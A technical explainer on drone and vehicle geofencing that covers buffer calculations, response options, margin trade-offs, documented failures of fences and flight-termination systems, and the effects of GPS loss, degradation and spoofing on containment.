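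The one-to-one rule makes the width of the ground risk buffer equal to the drone's height above the ground. In the version of *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* that applied until 1 October 2026, the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, worded this as a height no greater than the distance to uninvolved people. The buffer is wide enough if the drone comes down at an average angle of 45 degrees or steeper. Allowances for position errors, map errors and delays belong in the contingency volume, so the buffer only has to cover the horizontal distance the drone travels as it comes down.

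For slow multicopters, the rule leaves a wide margin. The S1000 travelled 15 metres from a height of 28.5 metres, and the Tarot travelled about 17 metres from 39 metres. Even NASA's worst case of 21 metres is well within the 30 metres the rule would require.

The rule leaves less margin as speed increases. Without drag, a falling drone travels farther horizontally than the height it fell from once its speed exceeds $\sqrt{gh/2}$, which is 24 m/s at a height of 120 metres, 12 m/s at 30 metres and 7 m/s at 10 metres. The rule is therefore weakest for drones that fly low and fast. With NASA's allowance for a 15-knot wind, the limit at 30 metres drops to about 9 m/s, and the survey drone at 10 m/s would need 33 metres, although air resistance might reduce this a little.

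A fixed-wing aircraft can overshoot the buffer by far more, because it may glide after its motor stops. If it travels 10 metres forward for every metre of descent, it can cover 300 metres from a height of 30 metres. EASA slides present the choice between the one-to-one rule and a calculated ballistic fall for rotary-wing drones. For a fixed-wing aircraft, designers must either force a steep descent, for example by locking the control surfaces to cause a spin, or leave room for the glide.

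A parachute causes a similar problem. A drone descending at 5 m/s under a parachute takes 6 seconds to come down from 30 metres, and a 15-knot wind carries it 46 metres in that time. The one-to-one buffer is too narrow whenever the wind is faster than the descent. EASA and the CAA both tell operators to recheck the buffer if they use a parachute.

Operators may also propose their own buffer. The slides require the analysis behind it to cover malfunctions, wind, delays, the drone's performance and the behaviour of devices such as parachutes. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, an online tool that follows a guide from the German aviation authority, takes wind speed and descent speed as inputs for this purpose.

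Torens, Nikodem and colleagues (2020), in *Geofencing requirements for onboard safe operation monitoring*, report that the version of SORA at the time gave a one-to-one buffer only a "low" robustness rating. For a higher rating, the operator had to account for the weather and the aircraft's behaviour in normal and emergency situations. They work at the German Aerospace Center on cargo drones that carry about a tonne, and they argue that a generic buffer for such aircraft may be extremely large or still not be safe. The calculations above support both concerns, since the one-to-one rule gives the S1000 almost twice the room it needed and a gliding aircraft a tenth of what it needed.

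### Choosing a response

The width of the margin depends on what the fence does at the boundary. Gentler responses save the vehicle, but they need more of the vehicle's systems to be working.

| Response | What must still work | Whom it may endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back or return to the start | Motors, flight control, position, a correct return point | People under the return route |
| Hover | Motors, flight control, position, battery | People below, if the drone is still there when the battery runs out |
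| Land at once | Motors, flight control, position if there is wind | People directly below or downwind |
| Parachute | Release mechanism, enough height, a drone that is not tumbling | People downwind |
| Cut the motors | The cutter or relay and its power supply | People along a short path ahead, who are hit at full falling speed |
| Brake (road vehicle) | Brakes and tyre grip | Passengers, and drivers behind |
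| Hold position (ship) | Engines or thrusters, steering, position | Other vessels, if the ship blocks a channel |

Stevens and Atkins, in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, simulated three ways of keeping a working drone inside the fence. In the first, the fence removes only the part of the pilot's command that would cross the boundary. This changes the flight least, but a pilot who does not know the fence is active may think the drone has stopped responding and overcorrect. In the second, the drone returns to its launch point. This is hard to misunderstand, but it may require a long flight there and back. In the third, a compromise, the drone moves a short distance inwards and waits.

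Stevens and Atkins also describe the fence in ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot, as it was in 2016. It reacted only after the drone had crossed the boundary. On multicopters, if the pilot overrode the return command, the software set a new boundary 20 metres further out. It repeated this until the drone was 100 metres outside the original fence, then ordered it to land. This is reasonable for a hobbyist over open country. In a field beside a road, the operator would have to draw the fence more than 100 metres inside the field's edge to keep the drone off the road.

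Returning to the launch point can itself cause an escape. In *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, Afman and colleagues cite a newspaper report of a poll of 774 owners of a popular small drone. Nearly a third had seen their drone fly away, and 122 never got it back. Afman and colleagues searched online discussions and concluded that the return function was the most common cause. Owners took off before the drone had saved its new starting point, so it headed for an old one. Online discussions are a poor measure of how often each cause occurs, but the mechanism is plausible, and a fence that triggers the return function carries the same risk.

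Hovering and landing also depend on systems that may have caused the emergency. The Tarot was already landing automatically when Safeguard stopped it, but without position control it was leaving its area. Afman and colleagues recorded another failure, in which a quadcopter's control board registered a constant throttle command that the pilot had not given. The drone climbed and drifted about 90 metres before its battery ran down. A "land" command may have no effect if the motors do not respond to the autopilot.

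Cutting the power avoids this dependence, but the drone hits the ground hard. When a 2.5 kg quadcopter crashed in one of their experiments, Afman and colleagues measured more than 10 g. They convert this to a force of about 250 newtons, which they estimate is enough to fracture a skull about half the time. The figure is rough because the drone hit the ground rather than a head. At 16 m/s, the speed the Tarot reached in its fall, a 2.5 kg drone carries 320 joules, well above the French limit of 69 joules that they cite. But the danger area is small. EASA guidelines treat a multicopter's steep fall as affecting less ground than a fixed-wing aircraft's shallow crash.

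To meet the French limit, a parachute would have to slow the same drone to about 7 m/s. It needs a minimum height to open, and people have to inspect and refold it regularly. Its lines can also catch on a tumbling drone. Afman and colleagues add that opening the parachute higher makes the landing spot less certain, so opening it as early as possible is not always best. They propose a device that shortens the propellers by swinging blades into them as they spin. The drone would then sink even at full throttle, perhaps with enough control left to steer away from people. They had built a proof of concept but report no flight results.

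A road vehicle has the advantage that it can stop and stay stopped. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², but 67 metres if a slippery surface allows only 3 m/s², so the margin depends on the state of the road. Cutting the drive power alone would let the car roll on, so the fence needs brakes that engage without the main computer. It should also avoid stopping the car in a fast lane if a safer place is within reach.

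A ship at sea often has no passive safe state. If it loses power, it drifts with the wind and current, and a current of 1 m/s carries it 3.6 kilometres in an hour. A ship needs working propulsion to hold its position for as long as the emergency lasts, unless the water is shallow enough to anchor and the seabed holds the anchor.

Designers can combine the responses and start with the gentlest. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (Afman, Franklin and colleagues, 2016) describes such a plan for a quadcopter meant to produce a few seconds of weightlessness by following a free-fall path. If the quadcopter strays from a cone around that path, the autopilot abandons the experiment and steers back to the centre. If it also leaves a larger "critical volume", whose edge is the terminate boundary in three dimensions, a separate system cuts the motors.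 Torens and colleagues also suggest turning first, and they insist on termination if the turn fails.

Each additional response needs its own distance. For a controlled stop, the Dronedesk calculator adds reaction distance to braking distance, much as Balachandran and colleagues do. It assumes that a drone tilted by an angle $\varphi$ to brake decelerates at $g\tan\varphi$. At 10 m/s, with a one-second reaction time and a 30-degree tilt, the drone needs 19 metres to stop. With the 43 metres for a power cut, the survey drone's working area must end 62 metres from the road. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and at 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, it needs about 70 metres just to turn parallel to the boundary.

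### What a wider margin costs

A margin takes area off every side of the field, so the loss adds up quickly. In a square field 100 metres across, a 10-metre margin leaves 64% of the area for work, a 20-metre margin leaves 36%, and a 30-metre margin leaves 16%.

If the operator keeps working close to the boundary instead, a wider margin produces more false trips, which are terminations when the vehicle was in no danger of leaving its area. In an invented example, a drone travels an average of 21 metres after crossing the terminate boundary, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. It makes 40 turns per flight, each planned at 30 metres from the hard boundary, and its actual turning points vary around that distance with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Both distances follow a bell curve.

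| Margin | Chance that a terminated drone still crosses the hard boundary | Chance that a normal flight ends in a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 24 m | 16% | 5% |
| 27 m | 2% | 94% |
| 30 m | 0.1% | almost certain |

No margin in the table is good on both counts. If the operator moves the turns to 36 metres from the boundary, a 30-metre margin gives 0.1% and 5%, but this gives up another 6 metres of crop along each edge. If the fence cuts power, every false trip drops a drone into the field, and an operator who loses several this way has a strong incentive to switch the fence off.

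It is more practical to reduce the distance that the drone needs. If the survey drone slows from 10 to 5 m/s near the edge and descends from 30 to 15 metres, the required margin falls from 43 metres to about 20. A fence can also recalculate its margin during the flight. Torens and colleagues point out that with a fixed margin, the operator may have to abandon a flight when the wind picks up, whereas with a fence that accounts for the wind, the flight can continue in a smaller area. However, the monitor then needs a wind measurement, and the drone can leave the permitted area if that measurement is too low.

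The width of the margin has no effect on some false trips, because Safeguard also cuts the motors, wherever the drone is, if either of its two GPS sources fails or if they disagree too much. A wide margin does not prevent every escape either. The bell curves in the example describe ordinary scatter, and no margin in the table would contain the drone if its position were wrong by 100 metres or the cutter did not fire.

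## In what ways have fences and cut-off systems failed?

A fence with a well-chosen margin can still fail if the boundary is in the wrong place, the prediction leaves something out, the response does not work, or the monitor has stopped. Investigators or operators have documented a case of each. Position errors caused by lost or faked satellite signals are a separate problem.

Several of the cases involve rockets. A rocket's flight corridor is a stay-in region, and its destruct system is a termination mechanism. *Lors d'un lancement*, a page for visitors to the launch site of the French space agency CNES, explains that if a rocket deviates dangerously, the agency destroys it before it can leave its corridor.

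### A boundary in the wrong place

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a light show with 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Each drone weighed about a kilogram and followed a programmed path. A "geo hard fence" was supposed to leave a safety area in front of the audience.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how the show went wrong. Shortly before the start, the crew restarted the whole fleet. All systems then showed green except those on two drones, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly and collided as they moved into the first figure, and many fell. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The pilot judged that pausing the show would be more dangerous than continuing, and the remaining drones finished and landed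 normally.

The crew saw the uneven lift-off immediately, but the operator found the errors in the fence only when reviewing the drones' logs. The whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the fence too close to the audience. A rotation of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The fence was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre, which presumably let each drone stray further from its path. A drone can confirm that it has received a fence, but the coordinates don't show where the audience is standing.

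Sky Elements proposed three remedies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): more time on site for crews, a chief pilot or deputy on call to verify each step, and more training for pilots. None of these is an automatic check, so a person would still have to notice the next wrong angle. The preliminary report also does not establish whether a correct fence would have protected the child, because a drone damaged in a collision may not respond to a fence.

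### A prediction that left out reaction time

In July 2019, the Australian company Alauda Racing brought a 95 kg quadcopter to Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England for a demonstration in front of about 200 guests. The aircraft had no satellite receiver, so it had no computed fence. The plan relied on a pilot, spotters who would call out if the aircraft strayed, and a "kill switch" for the motors. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, shows that the plan depended on the same prediction as a geofence, and that the prediction was wrong.

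The operator calculated that an aircraft flying at 11 m/s and a height of 20 metres would travel 22 metres after the motors stopped. This was within the 45-metre buffer zone, and the spectators' platform was another 30 metres beyond that. The CAA considered the calculation too simple to use as justification in the safety case, but its permit adopted the speed limit that the operator had based on it.

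The calculation assumed that someone would cut the motors instantly. The table shows how much time they would have had if the aircraft had been at the edge of the display area and heading for the spectators. The first two rows are the AAIB's figures, and the third applies the same method to the highest speed in the actual flight.

| Speed | Distance travelled while falling | Time to react before it would land beyond the buffer | Time to react before it could hit the platform |
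|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s (limit in the permit) | 22 m | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 m/s (maximum in the operator's safety case) | 34 m | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 25 m/s (fastest in the flight) | 50 m | none | 1.0 s |

European guidance assumes a reaction time of 2 seconds, but the operator's procedure would have taken much longer. If the pilot lost the signal, he was to repeat "dark" over the radio while the spotters looked for people in the way. He was then to try to regain the connection, perhaps by walking closer, and only then call "kill".

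No one stopped the flight for speeding, although two CAA officials were among the guests. The aircraft had no flight recorder, so the AAIB had a specialist work out its speed from video. The AAIB also found that the operator had drawn the display area on a satellite image from 2015. The aerodrome had narrowed the runway by 15 metres in 2017, so the line on the plan no longer matched the edge the pilot could see. The AAIB recommended that the CAA publish guidance on defining such areas with current maps, accurate trajectories and realistic reaction times.

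### A termination that took 40 seconds

On the first flight test of SpaceX's Starship rocket, on 20 April 2023, the monitor detected the problem but the response was too slow. According to the company statement in Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*, leaking propellant caused fires at the rear of the booster. The fires eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer, and SpaceX lost control of the vehicle. An automated safety system still recognised that the rocket was off course and issued a destruct command. The fires that disabled the controls had therefore not disabled the monitor, which is the purpose of keeping the two independent.

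The rocket broke up later than it should have. MyRGV quotes an FAA letter that describes "an unexpected delay" between the activation of the safety system and the break-up, whereas Insurance Journal (2023) reports Elon Musk's estimate that the destruct command itself came about 40 seconds late. The FAA's account is probably more reliable because it follows a formal investigation and matches SpaceX's own later description.

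According to Aerospace America, SpaceX also said that all the detonators had fired as expected. If so, every part of the termination system worked, but the rocket still held together. The magazine found no official public account of how the system should have worked or what went wrong. The FAA did not release the mishap report, but it required 63 corrective actions across the vehicle and launch site. SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the termination system.

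A delay of this kind would carry a vehicle past any practical margin. At 10 m/s, the survey drone would fly 400 metres in 40 seconds, about nine times the 43 metres its fence allows for. Testing the signal, or even the detonators, would not necessarily reveal the problem, because the margin depends on how quickly the vehicle stops. The two real falls in NASA's Safeguard tests could have exposed such a fault, but the rehearsals could not, because the terminate signal only lit a lamp.

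### A cut-off that may already have been dead

The kill switch, the last safeguard on the aircraft at Goodwood, also failed. Just over a minute into the flight, the pilot realised he had lost control and told the colleague next to him to use it. The colleague had to type a command into a laptop, which sent it through a bare transmitter hanging from a USB cable. The command had no effect. The aircraft levelled itself, kept its last throttle setting and climbed for more than four minutes.

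The drone reached about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt. The AAIB calculated an impact energy of 24,800 joules, about 300 times the 80-joule limit for deliberately flying over uninvolved people under European rules for low-risk flights.

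The kill switch had worked in a test on the ground before take-off. Three features of its design then allowed it to fail without anyone knowing:

- The radio link was one-way. The switch on the aircraft could not confirm that it was still receiving, so the crew would discover a lost connection only when they needed it.
- The switch controlled a relay that was closed by default. If the switch lost power or broke, the flight controller kept running as if everything were normal.
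- The crew had tested the range of the pilot's radio by carrying the control box round the edge of the flight area, but they had not done the same for the kill switch.

The kill switch was also only partly independent of the flight controller. It had its own battery and radio frequency, but the two systems shared a box and depended on the same relay. That box came from a second aircraft, which had made a hard landing the day before, and the AAIB thought that reusing it might have contributed to the loss of control. Investigators found the relay and a power lead detached from the kill switch's circuit board. When they reconnected both parts, the switch worked every time. The impact may have torn the parts off, or they may have come loose earlier. Without recorded data, the AAIB could not establish exactly why the crew lost control. It is also unclear whether the switch failed because of its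 circuit board or its radio link.

The AAIB would have wired the relay the other way round, so that a failed kill switch would cut the power and the aircraft would fall within the empty display area. It also thought it would be safer for the motors to stop automatically as soon as the pilot's radio link was lost. Its 15 recommendations included radio surveys for any safety system that depends on a link, minimum standards for such systems, and a recorder that logs their failures. Continuously checking the monitor itself would have addressed the problem more directly.

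### The same wrong number in two units

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial units, which track orientation and movement using internal sensors. Before launch, engineers had to set the compass direction that the units would use as their reference. For flight VA241, on 25 January 2018, this should have been 70 degrees, but both units received the usual 90 degrees, according to the European Space Agency's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018).

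The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds. Comparing the two units would have shown that they agreed. Arianespace (2018), the launch company, said the rocket and its flight program worked perfectly. A fence that took its position from these units would have shown the rocket on its planned course.

Observers on the ground had better information. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) reports that a CNES display showed the track veering south of the planned line. But according to SpaceNews, the alarm came nine and a half minutes into the flight, when the rocket left the view of a ground station that was following the planned path. Nobody tried to destroy the rocket, and both satellites reached orbit, though not the intended one.

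Whether this counts as a failed fence depends on how close the rocket came to the town of Kourou. Lachaud claimed in *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*, a parliamentary question to the French government, that it had flown over the town. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, replied that it had come closer than earlier launches but had not flown over Kourou. The fence failed if the rocket entered the area where its debris could have endangered people, even though the picture on the screen was correct. Otherwise, the safety officers were right to let it continue. Vidal also argued that the rocket was never dangerous because it was working perfectly. This argument is weak because a rocket can break down at any point in its flight, and the danger to a town depends on where the pieces would land.

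The enquiry commission recommended stricter control of mission data and additional consistency checks. According to ESA, the simulator test before each launch did not verify a few of the parameters, and the action plan gave these particular attention.

### Stopping a flight that was going well

Rocket Lab lost the first flight of its Electron rocket, launched from New Zealand in May 2017, to a false trip. Safety officers monitored the flight from the ground. NASA notes that such officers rely on ground-based tracking and telemetry, the data a rocket transmits about itself. Four minutes after lift-off, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, a contractor's equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, so the officers followed standard procedure and ended the flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), Electron's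 termination system shuts down the engines.

The rocket was on course, but the equipment reported it in the wrong position. NBR's *Rocket Lab reveals result of investigation into first test launch* (2017) explains that this happened because the contractor had not enabled forward error correction, which sends extra data so that the receiver can repair errors in a signal. The problem appeared only after four minutes, possibly because a rocket's signal weakens with distance.

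Rocket Lab's own equipment had recorded a normal trajectory. The company investigated for two months under FAA oversight and reviewed more than 25,000 channels of data, SatNews (2017) reported. Its chief executive, Peter Beck, told SpaceTech Asia that the flight had ended because of "an incorrect tick box". The company called the fix simple and put corrective procedures in place.

The officers still made a reasonable decision. Without data, they could not tell a healthy rocket from one that had gone off course, and at that stage of a flight a rocket can travel kilometres in a few seconds. Using Rocket Lab's data as a second source might have saved the flight, but it would have made the officers partly dependent on the company whose rocket they might have to stop.

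Alauda's aircraft kept flying at Goodwood after its link was lost, but safety officers ended Electron's flight when the same thing happened. Safeguard also ends the flight, cutting the motors if it loses one of its GPS sources. This is safer above empty ground, but any wrong setting or loose cable could end a flight unnecessarily.

### Fences that people remove

A working fence can still be removed because people find it inconvenient. DJI had voluntarily built no-fly zones into its drones since 2013. On 13 January 2025, it replaced those in most of its US products with "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). The app still warns the pilot near an airport, but according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, it no longer prevents the flight. DJI had begun the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

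In a second statement, DJI gave its reasons. Aviation authorities hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never made geofencing mandatory. The zones did not always match the FAA's official map. Pilots who already had the FAA's permission, including emergency services on urgent missions, still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to unlock the zone. These cases resemble false trips because the fence stopped people who were allowed to fly, and DJI eventually stopped blocking flights altogether.

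DJI claims "no evidence of increased risk" after the change in Europe, but it gives no figures for flights or violations before and after. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* contrasts the decision with a recent collision between a DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. That collision happened before the change, so it is not evidence of the change's effects. DJI's fence was meant to restrain pilots, but false trips give operators of containment fences a similar reason to switch theirs off.

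People can also remove safeguards without telling anyone. Alauda's safety case specified a kill switch for every spotter, but there was only one on the day of the flight. The plan required a spotter 150 metres from the pilot, but nobody stood there. The aircraft took off 85 metres from the agreed spot, and the pilot skipped the brief hover in which he should have checked the controls. The AAIB thought this check might have revealed a problem while he could still abort the flight.

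### What a collection of failures can show

These cases show that each kind of failure can happen and how it can get past the usual checks. In Orlando, French Guiana and New Zealand, the wrong setting was in place before lift-off, and nobody found it in time. In Orlando, this happened although the crew had a screen full of green indicators. The cases are therefore useful as a list of things to test.

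The reported cases cannot show which kind of failure is most common, mainly because nobody counts how often a fence or cut-off system is called on to act. Figures for lost drones don't measure this either. The AAIB cites a CAA survey in which 26% of drone owners had lost a drone, and more than half of the missing drones had disappeared because of battery loss, poor signal or a technical failure. It also mentions 16 losses of control with one type of drone in 20 months. Neither figure includes the number of flights, how many of the drones had a fence, or whether the fence was working.

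Fence failures are even harder to count when they happen on flights that never needed the fence. Suppose an operator makes 10,000 flights, the fence is not working on 1% of them, and the autopilot heads for the boundary on one flight in 1,000. The fence will be out on about 100 flights and needed on about 10. If fence failures and autopilot errors are independent, the operator has about a 90% chance of never seeing an escape. In that case, no accident database would include the 100 or so flights made without a working fence.

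The accounts of known failures also vary in quality. Among these cases, only the AAIB's report is a full, published investigation by an independent body. The Orlando report is preliminary, the Starship report is unpublished, and the public explanation of the Electron failure comes from Rocket Lab. First accounts can be badly wrong. About seven weeks after the Goodwood accident, Alauda told the CAA in its official report that the crew had deliberately not used the kill switch because the aircraft was above the crowd. The company's chief pilot later confirmed to investigators that events had unfolded differently. Without the investigation, the record would not have shown that the kill switch failed.

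## What happens to a fence when GPS is lost, degraded or faked?

The monitor can only check the position that its receiver reports. If the receiver loses the satellite signals, it reports no position. If the signals are few, weak or reflected, the reported position is wrong by metres and no alarm sounds. If someone imitates the signals, the receiver reports a false but plausible position.

### How much error a margin can absorb

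In the 200-metre-wide survey field, a drone flying at 10 m/s needs a 43-metre margin for a power cut, so the terminate boundary is 157 metres from the western side. The line below shows a drone whose receiver gives a position 50 metres west of its true one.

```
100 m          130 m        157 m       180 m     200 m
|--------------R------------T-----------D---------H-----
```

R is the reported position, D the drone's real position, T the terminate boundary and H the hard boundary. The drone is 23 metres past the terminate boundary, but the monitor calculates that the drone has 27 metres left before reaching it.

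Only 3 of the 43 metres allow for position error. The other 40 cover the delay, the fall, the wind and a small reserve. If the drone is $e$ metres further east than its receiver reports, the motors stop at $157 + e$ metres, and the drone can land as far east as $197 + e$ metres.

| Error | Real position when the motors stop | Furthest landing point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 157 m | 197 m, inside the field |
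| 3 m | 160 m | 200 m, on the edge |
| 20 m | 177 m | 217 m, beyond the edge |
| 50 m | 207 m | 247 m, and the drone crossed the edge under power |

The margin therefore guarantees containment only for errors of up to 3 metres. With a larger error, the drone may still land in the field if the wind is light or the fall is short. If the error exceeds the whole margin, the drone crosses the hard boundary before the fence acts. To absorb an error of 50 metres, the operator would need a 90-metre margin, almost half the width of the field.

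An error in the other direction causes a false trip. If the receiver places the drone 50 metres too far east, the fence cuts the motors while the drone is still 93 metres from the road.

### Loss: carry on or terminate?

A receiver that loses satellite signals normally flags the loss, so the monitor can respond at once. The monitor can terminate the flight or coast, which means temporarily estimating the position from inertial sensors.

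Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The computer adds up the acceleration to get the speed, and the speed to get the distance, so a constant error $a$ in the acceleration grows into a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$. The computer must also subtract gravity, which requires an accurate estimate of the drone's tilt. If that estimate is off by one degree, the computer counts part of gravity as a horizontal acceleration of 0.17 m/s². The resulting position error reaches the 3-metre allowance in about 6 seconds. It is 2 metres after 5 seconds, 9 metres after 10 seconds and 77 metres after 30 seconds.

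A simpler way to limit the coasting time is to assume that the drone flies straight at the boundary. If its last good position was 103 metres from the road and it cannot exceed 10 m/s, it needs at least 6 seconds to reach the terminate boundary. This calculation requires no inertial sensor, but the speed limit must be one that even a malfunctioning drone cannot exceed.

*DesCert* sets out a coasting plan for a multicopter. After 3 seconds without GPS, the drone hovers for 5 seconds. If the signal has not returned by then, the drone flies back to its last completed waypoint on inertial sensors alone and lands there, because GPS worked at that waypoint earlier and may work there again. This makes sense if a hill or building blocked the signal, but a jammer may well cover the waypoint too. If the waypoint is 100 metres back and the landing takes 12 seconds, the drone has flown without GPS for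 about 30 seconds when it touches down, long enough for the 77-metre error.

The same plan ranks emergencies by priority. Loss of GPS ranks above a breach of the fence, which is sensible because the monitor cannot test for a breach without a position. But a low battery ranks above both, and if the battery is moderately low, the plan calls for a return to the launch point. During a GPS outage, that manoeuvre needs the missing position.

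Safeguard cuts the motors when either GPS source fails. This rule needs no estimate of position, but it can destroy a drone over a brief gap in reception. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the drone coast for as long as the worst-case calculation allows and then cutting the power.

An accident in Wallsend, in north-east England, shows what can happen if a drone does neither. AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020) describes how a 12.8 kg drone was starting an automatic survey of a construction site in December 2019 when its controller displayed a GPS-compass error. The autopilot switched to a mode that kept the drone level and at a constant altitude but did not hold its position, so a 13-knot wind carried it away. The pilot selected the return function several times, but the error had disabled it. The joysticks would still have worked, but nobody used them. After 75 seconds the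 drone hit the roof of a house and fell into the empty garden.

The manufacturer blamed interference with the drone's magnetic compass, and the drone recorded a GPS track of its drift, so GPS may have been working. A separate monitor that used GPS but not the compass could probably have cut the motors at the edge of the site.

A 2018 light show in Hong Kong lost far more drones. A Tourism Board official told McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang that GPS jamming had brought down 46 of the 100 drones over Victoria Harbour and caused at least HK$1 million in damage. According to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, the board's director, Anthony Lau, said an initial police investigation had ruled out hacking. ZDNET quotes him as saying that the drones could return to their take-off point, but the jamming signals were "so strong that many of them just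 dropped from the air".

This explanation comes from the organiser, which had an interest in blaming an outsider. Jamming GPS does not by itself stop a drone's motors. The show drones may have been programmed to land or shut down when they lost their position, or the jamming may also have affected their command link. In either case the return function was little use, because a drone cannot navigate back without a position.

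### Where satellite signals never arrive

Underwater vehicles routinely work without GPS because seawater absorbs its signals within centimetres. A vehicle gets a position at the surface, then estimates its movement from its heading and speed, often measuring the speed by bouncing sound off the seabed. If the error in its estimated position grows by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it reaches 50 metres after 10 kilometres. The fence's allowance for position error has to grow at the same rate, which shrinks the permitted area until the vehicle surfaces or measures its distance from acoustic beacons at known positions.

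Rock also blocks GPS signals, so a vehicle in an underground mine needs radio beacons, or a laser scanner that matches the tunnel walls to a map, to find its position. The walls contain the vehicle in most directions, but it still needs a fence at a junction where people are working.

Some GPS signals get indoors through windows and thin roofs, but they are weakened and reflected, so a receiver may report a position that is tens of metres wrong instead of none at all. It is usually better for a warehouse robot's fence not to use GPS. A robot that also works in the yard has to switch positioning systems at the door, and if the two systems' maps are misaligned by a metre, the fence shifts by a metre.

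### Degradation: wrong by metres, with no alarm

The same problem occurs outdoors near tall buildings, which reflect signals and hide part of the sky, so the satellites still in view may be close together.

In a two-dimensional example, two distance measurements place the receiver where two lines cross. If the lines cross at right angles, a 1-metre error in one measurement moves the crossing point by 1 metre. If they cross at 10 degrees, the same error moves it by almost 6 metres.

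The drone's own body can also block an antenna's view of the sky, as it did when Safeguard's antennas were on the lower tray. Geuther and colleagues report that moving them to the upper deck reduced the position error by "approximately 500%" and the altitude error by 200%. An error can't shrink by more than 100%, so they probably meant that the position error was about five times as large on the tray and the altitude error about twice as large.

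On that reading, a standard deviation of 1.5 metres with the antennas on top would become 7.5 metres with them on the tray. Two standard deviations would then take up 15 metres instead of 3, so the survey drone's margin would grow from 43 to 55 metres. An operator who kept the old margin would have a weaker fence, even though the software was unchanged.

Comparing Safeguard's two GPS sources might not reveal such an error. If both antennas are under the same part of the drone, it blocks much the same part of the sky for each, and both sources may be wrong in a similar way.

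The pilot's screen is not an independent check. In February 2020, a drone photographing a London construction site became erratic and hit a concrete structure. Its GPS and compass had performed poorly from the start of the flight. The AAIB, which investigated, thought the drone had probably not set its return point correctly, although the pilot's screen appeared to show the point in the right place.

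### Spoofing: false but plausible

Spoofing can shift the reported position by any distance, and the false position can look normal. If the drone has left the field but the false position is inside it, the fence does nothing. If the drone is still inside but the false position is outside, the fence cuts the motors of a healthy drone, so the attacker in effect controls the cut-off.

A lost signal is easier to handle than a faked one because the receiver normally flags the loss. The US Army appears to apply this reasoning at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where some tests involve spoofing. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the Army placed powerful jammers along the edge of the range so that the false signals would not mislead civilian aircraft. Nearby pilots then lose GPS, but they should at least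 notice the loss.

### Why a shared receiver is worse

The false position disables the fence, but something else, such as an autopilot error, must still cause the drone to leave the field. If the autopilot and the monitor share a receiver, the false position can also cause the autopilot to fly the drone out.

Suppose the survey drone is hovering 130 metres from the western side, and its reported position starts to slide west at 1 m/s. The autopilot responds as it would to wind drift, by steering east. The reported position stays at 130 metres, but the real drone moves east at 1 m/s, passing the terminate boundary after 27 seconds and reaching the road after 70. Although the autopilot and the monitor are both working as designed, the monitor calculates a closure rate of zero and a distance of 27 metres to the terminate boundary throughout.

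A monitor with its own correct position would cut the motors after 27 seconds. If only the monitor's position were false, the autopilot would keep the drone hovering over the wheat. Because the autopilot and monitor share a receiver, a single error can both carry the drone out and disable the fence. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts.

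In Europe, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022) calls for the position that triggers an automatic flight termination to come from a different system from the one used in normal flight. The two systems can use the same technology, so a second GPS receiver is enough.

For a typical operation of this kind, EASA assumes that the drone leaves its permitted volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours and that the termination system has a less than 1 in 100 chance of failing. EASA multiplies these probabilities to conclude that the drone should leave the surrounding ground risk buffer less than once in 100,000 flight hours.

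This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A loose connector is likely to affect only one receiver, but a false signal can reach both. If, hypothetically, false signals led a drone out of its area once in every 10,000 flight hours and the monitor missed the error each time, the drone would escape ten times as often as EASA's limit allows, however reliable the cut-off was.

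EASA considered requiring different technologies but decided this would be disproportionate, because it credits the termination system with only modest reliability and limits the simplified method to lower-risk operations. That is a reasonable argument about proportionality, but the receivers are still not independent. EASA's underlying requirement for higher-risk surroundings also rules out an escape caused by a single failure of "any external system supporting the operation". EASA treats separate systems as sufficient to meet this requirement, but if GPS counts as an external system, two GPS receivers do not obviously meet it.

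A second GPS receiver is still worth having because it protects against a broken receiver. If jamming blocks both, a fence that ends the operation when GPS is lost still works. To protect against false signals, the monitor needs another way to check the position, such as the ground transmitters that NASA used with Safeguard.

### How common is interference?

Some interference is official and planned. In *Upcoming Jamming Activity Jul/Aug 2026* (2026), the UK CAA warned of "a significant number of jamming activities" over the two months and said that most such events affect satellite navigation and the licence-exempt radio frequencies that drones use. A drone can therefore lose its position and its link to the pilot at the same time, which makes the pilot a less reliable backup when the fence fails.

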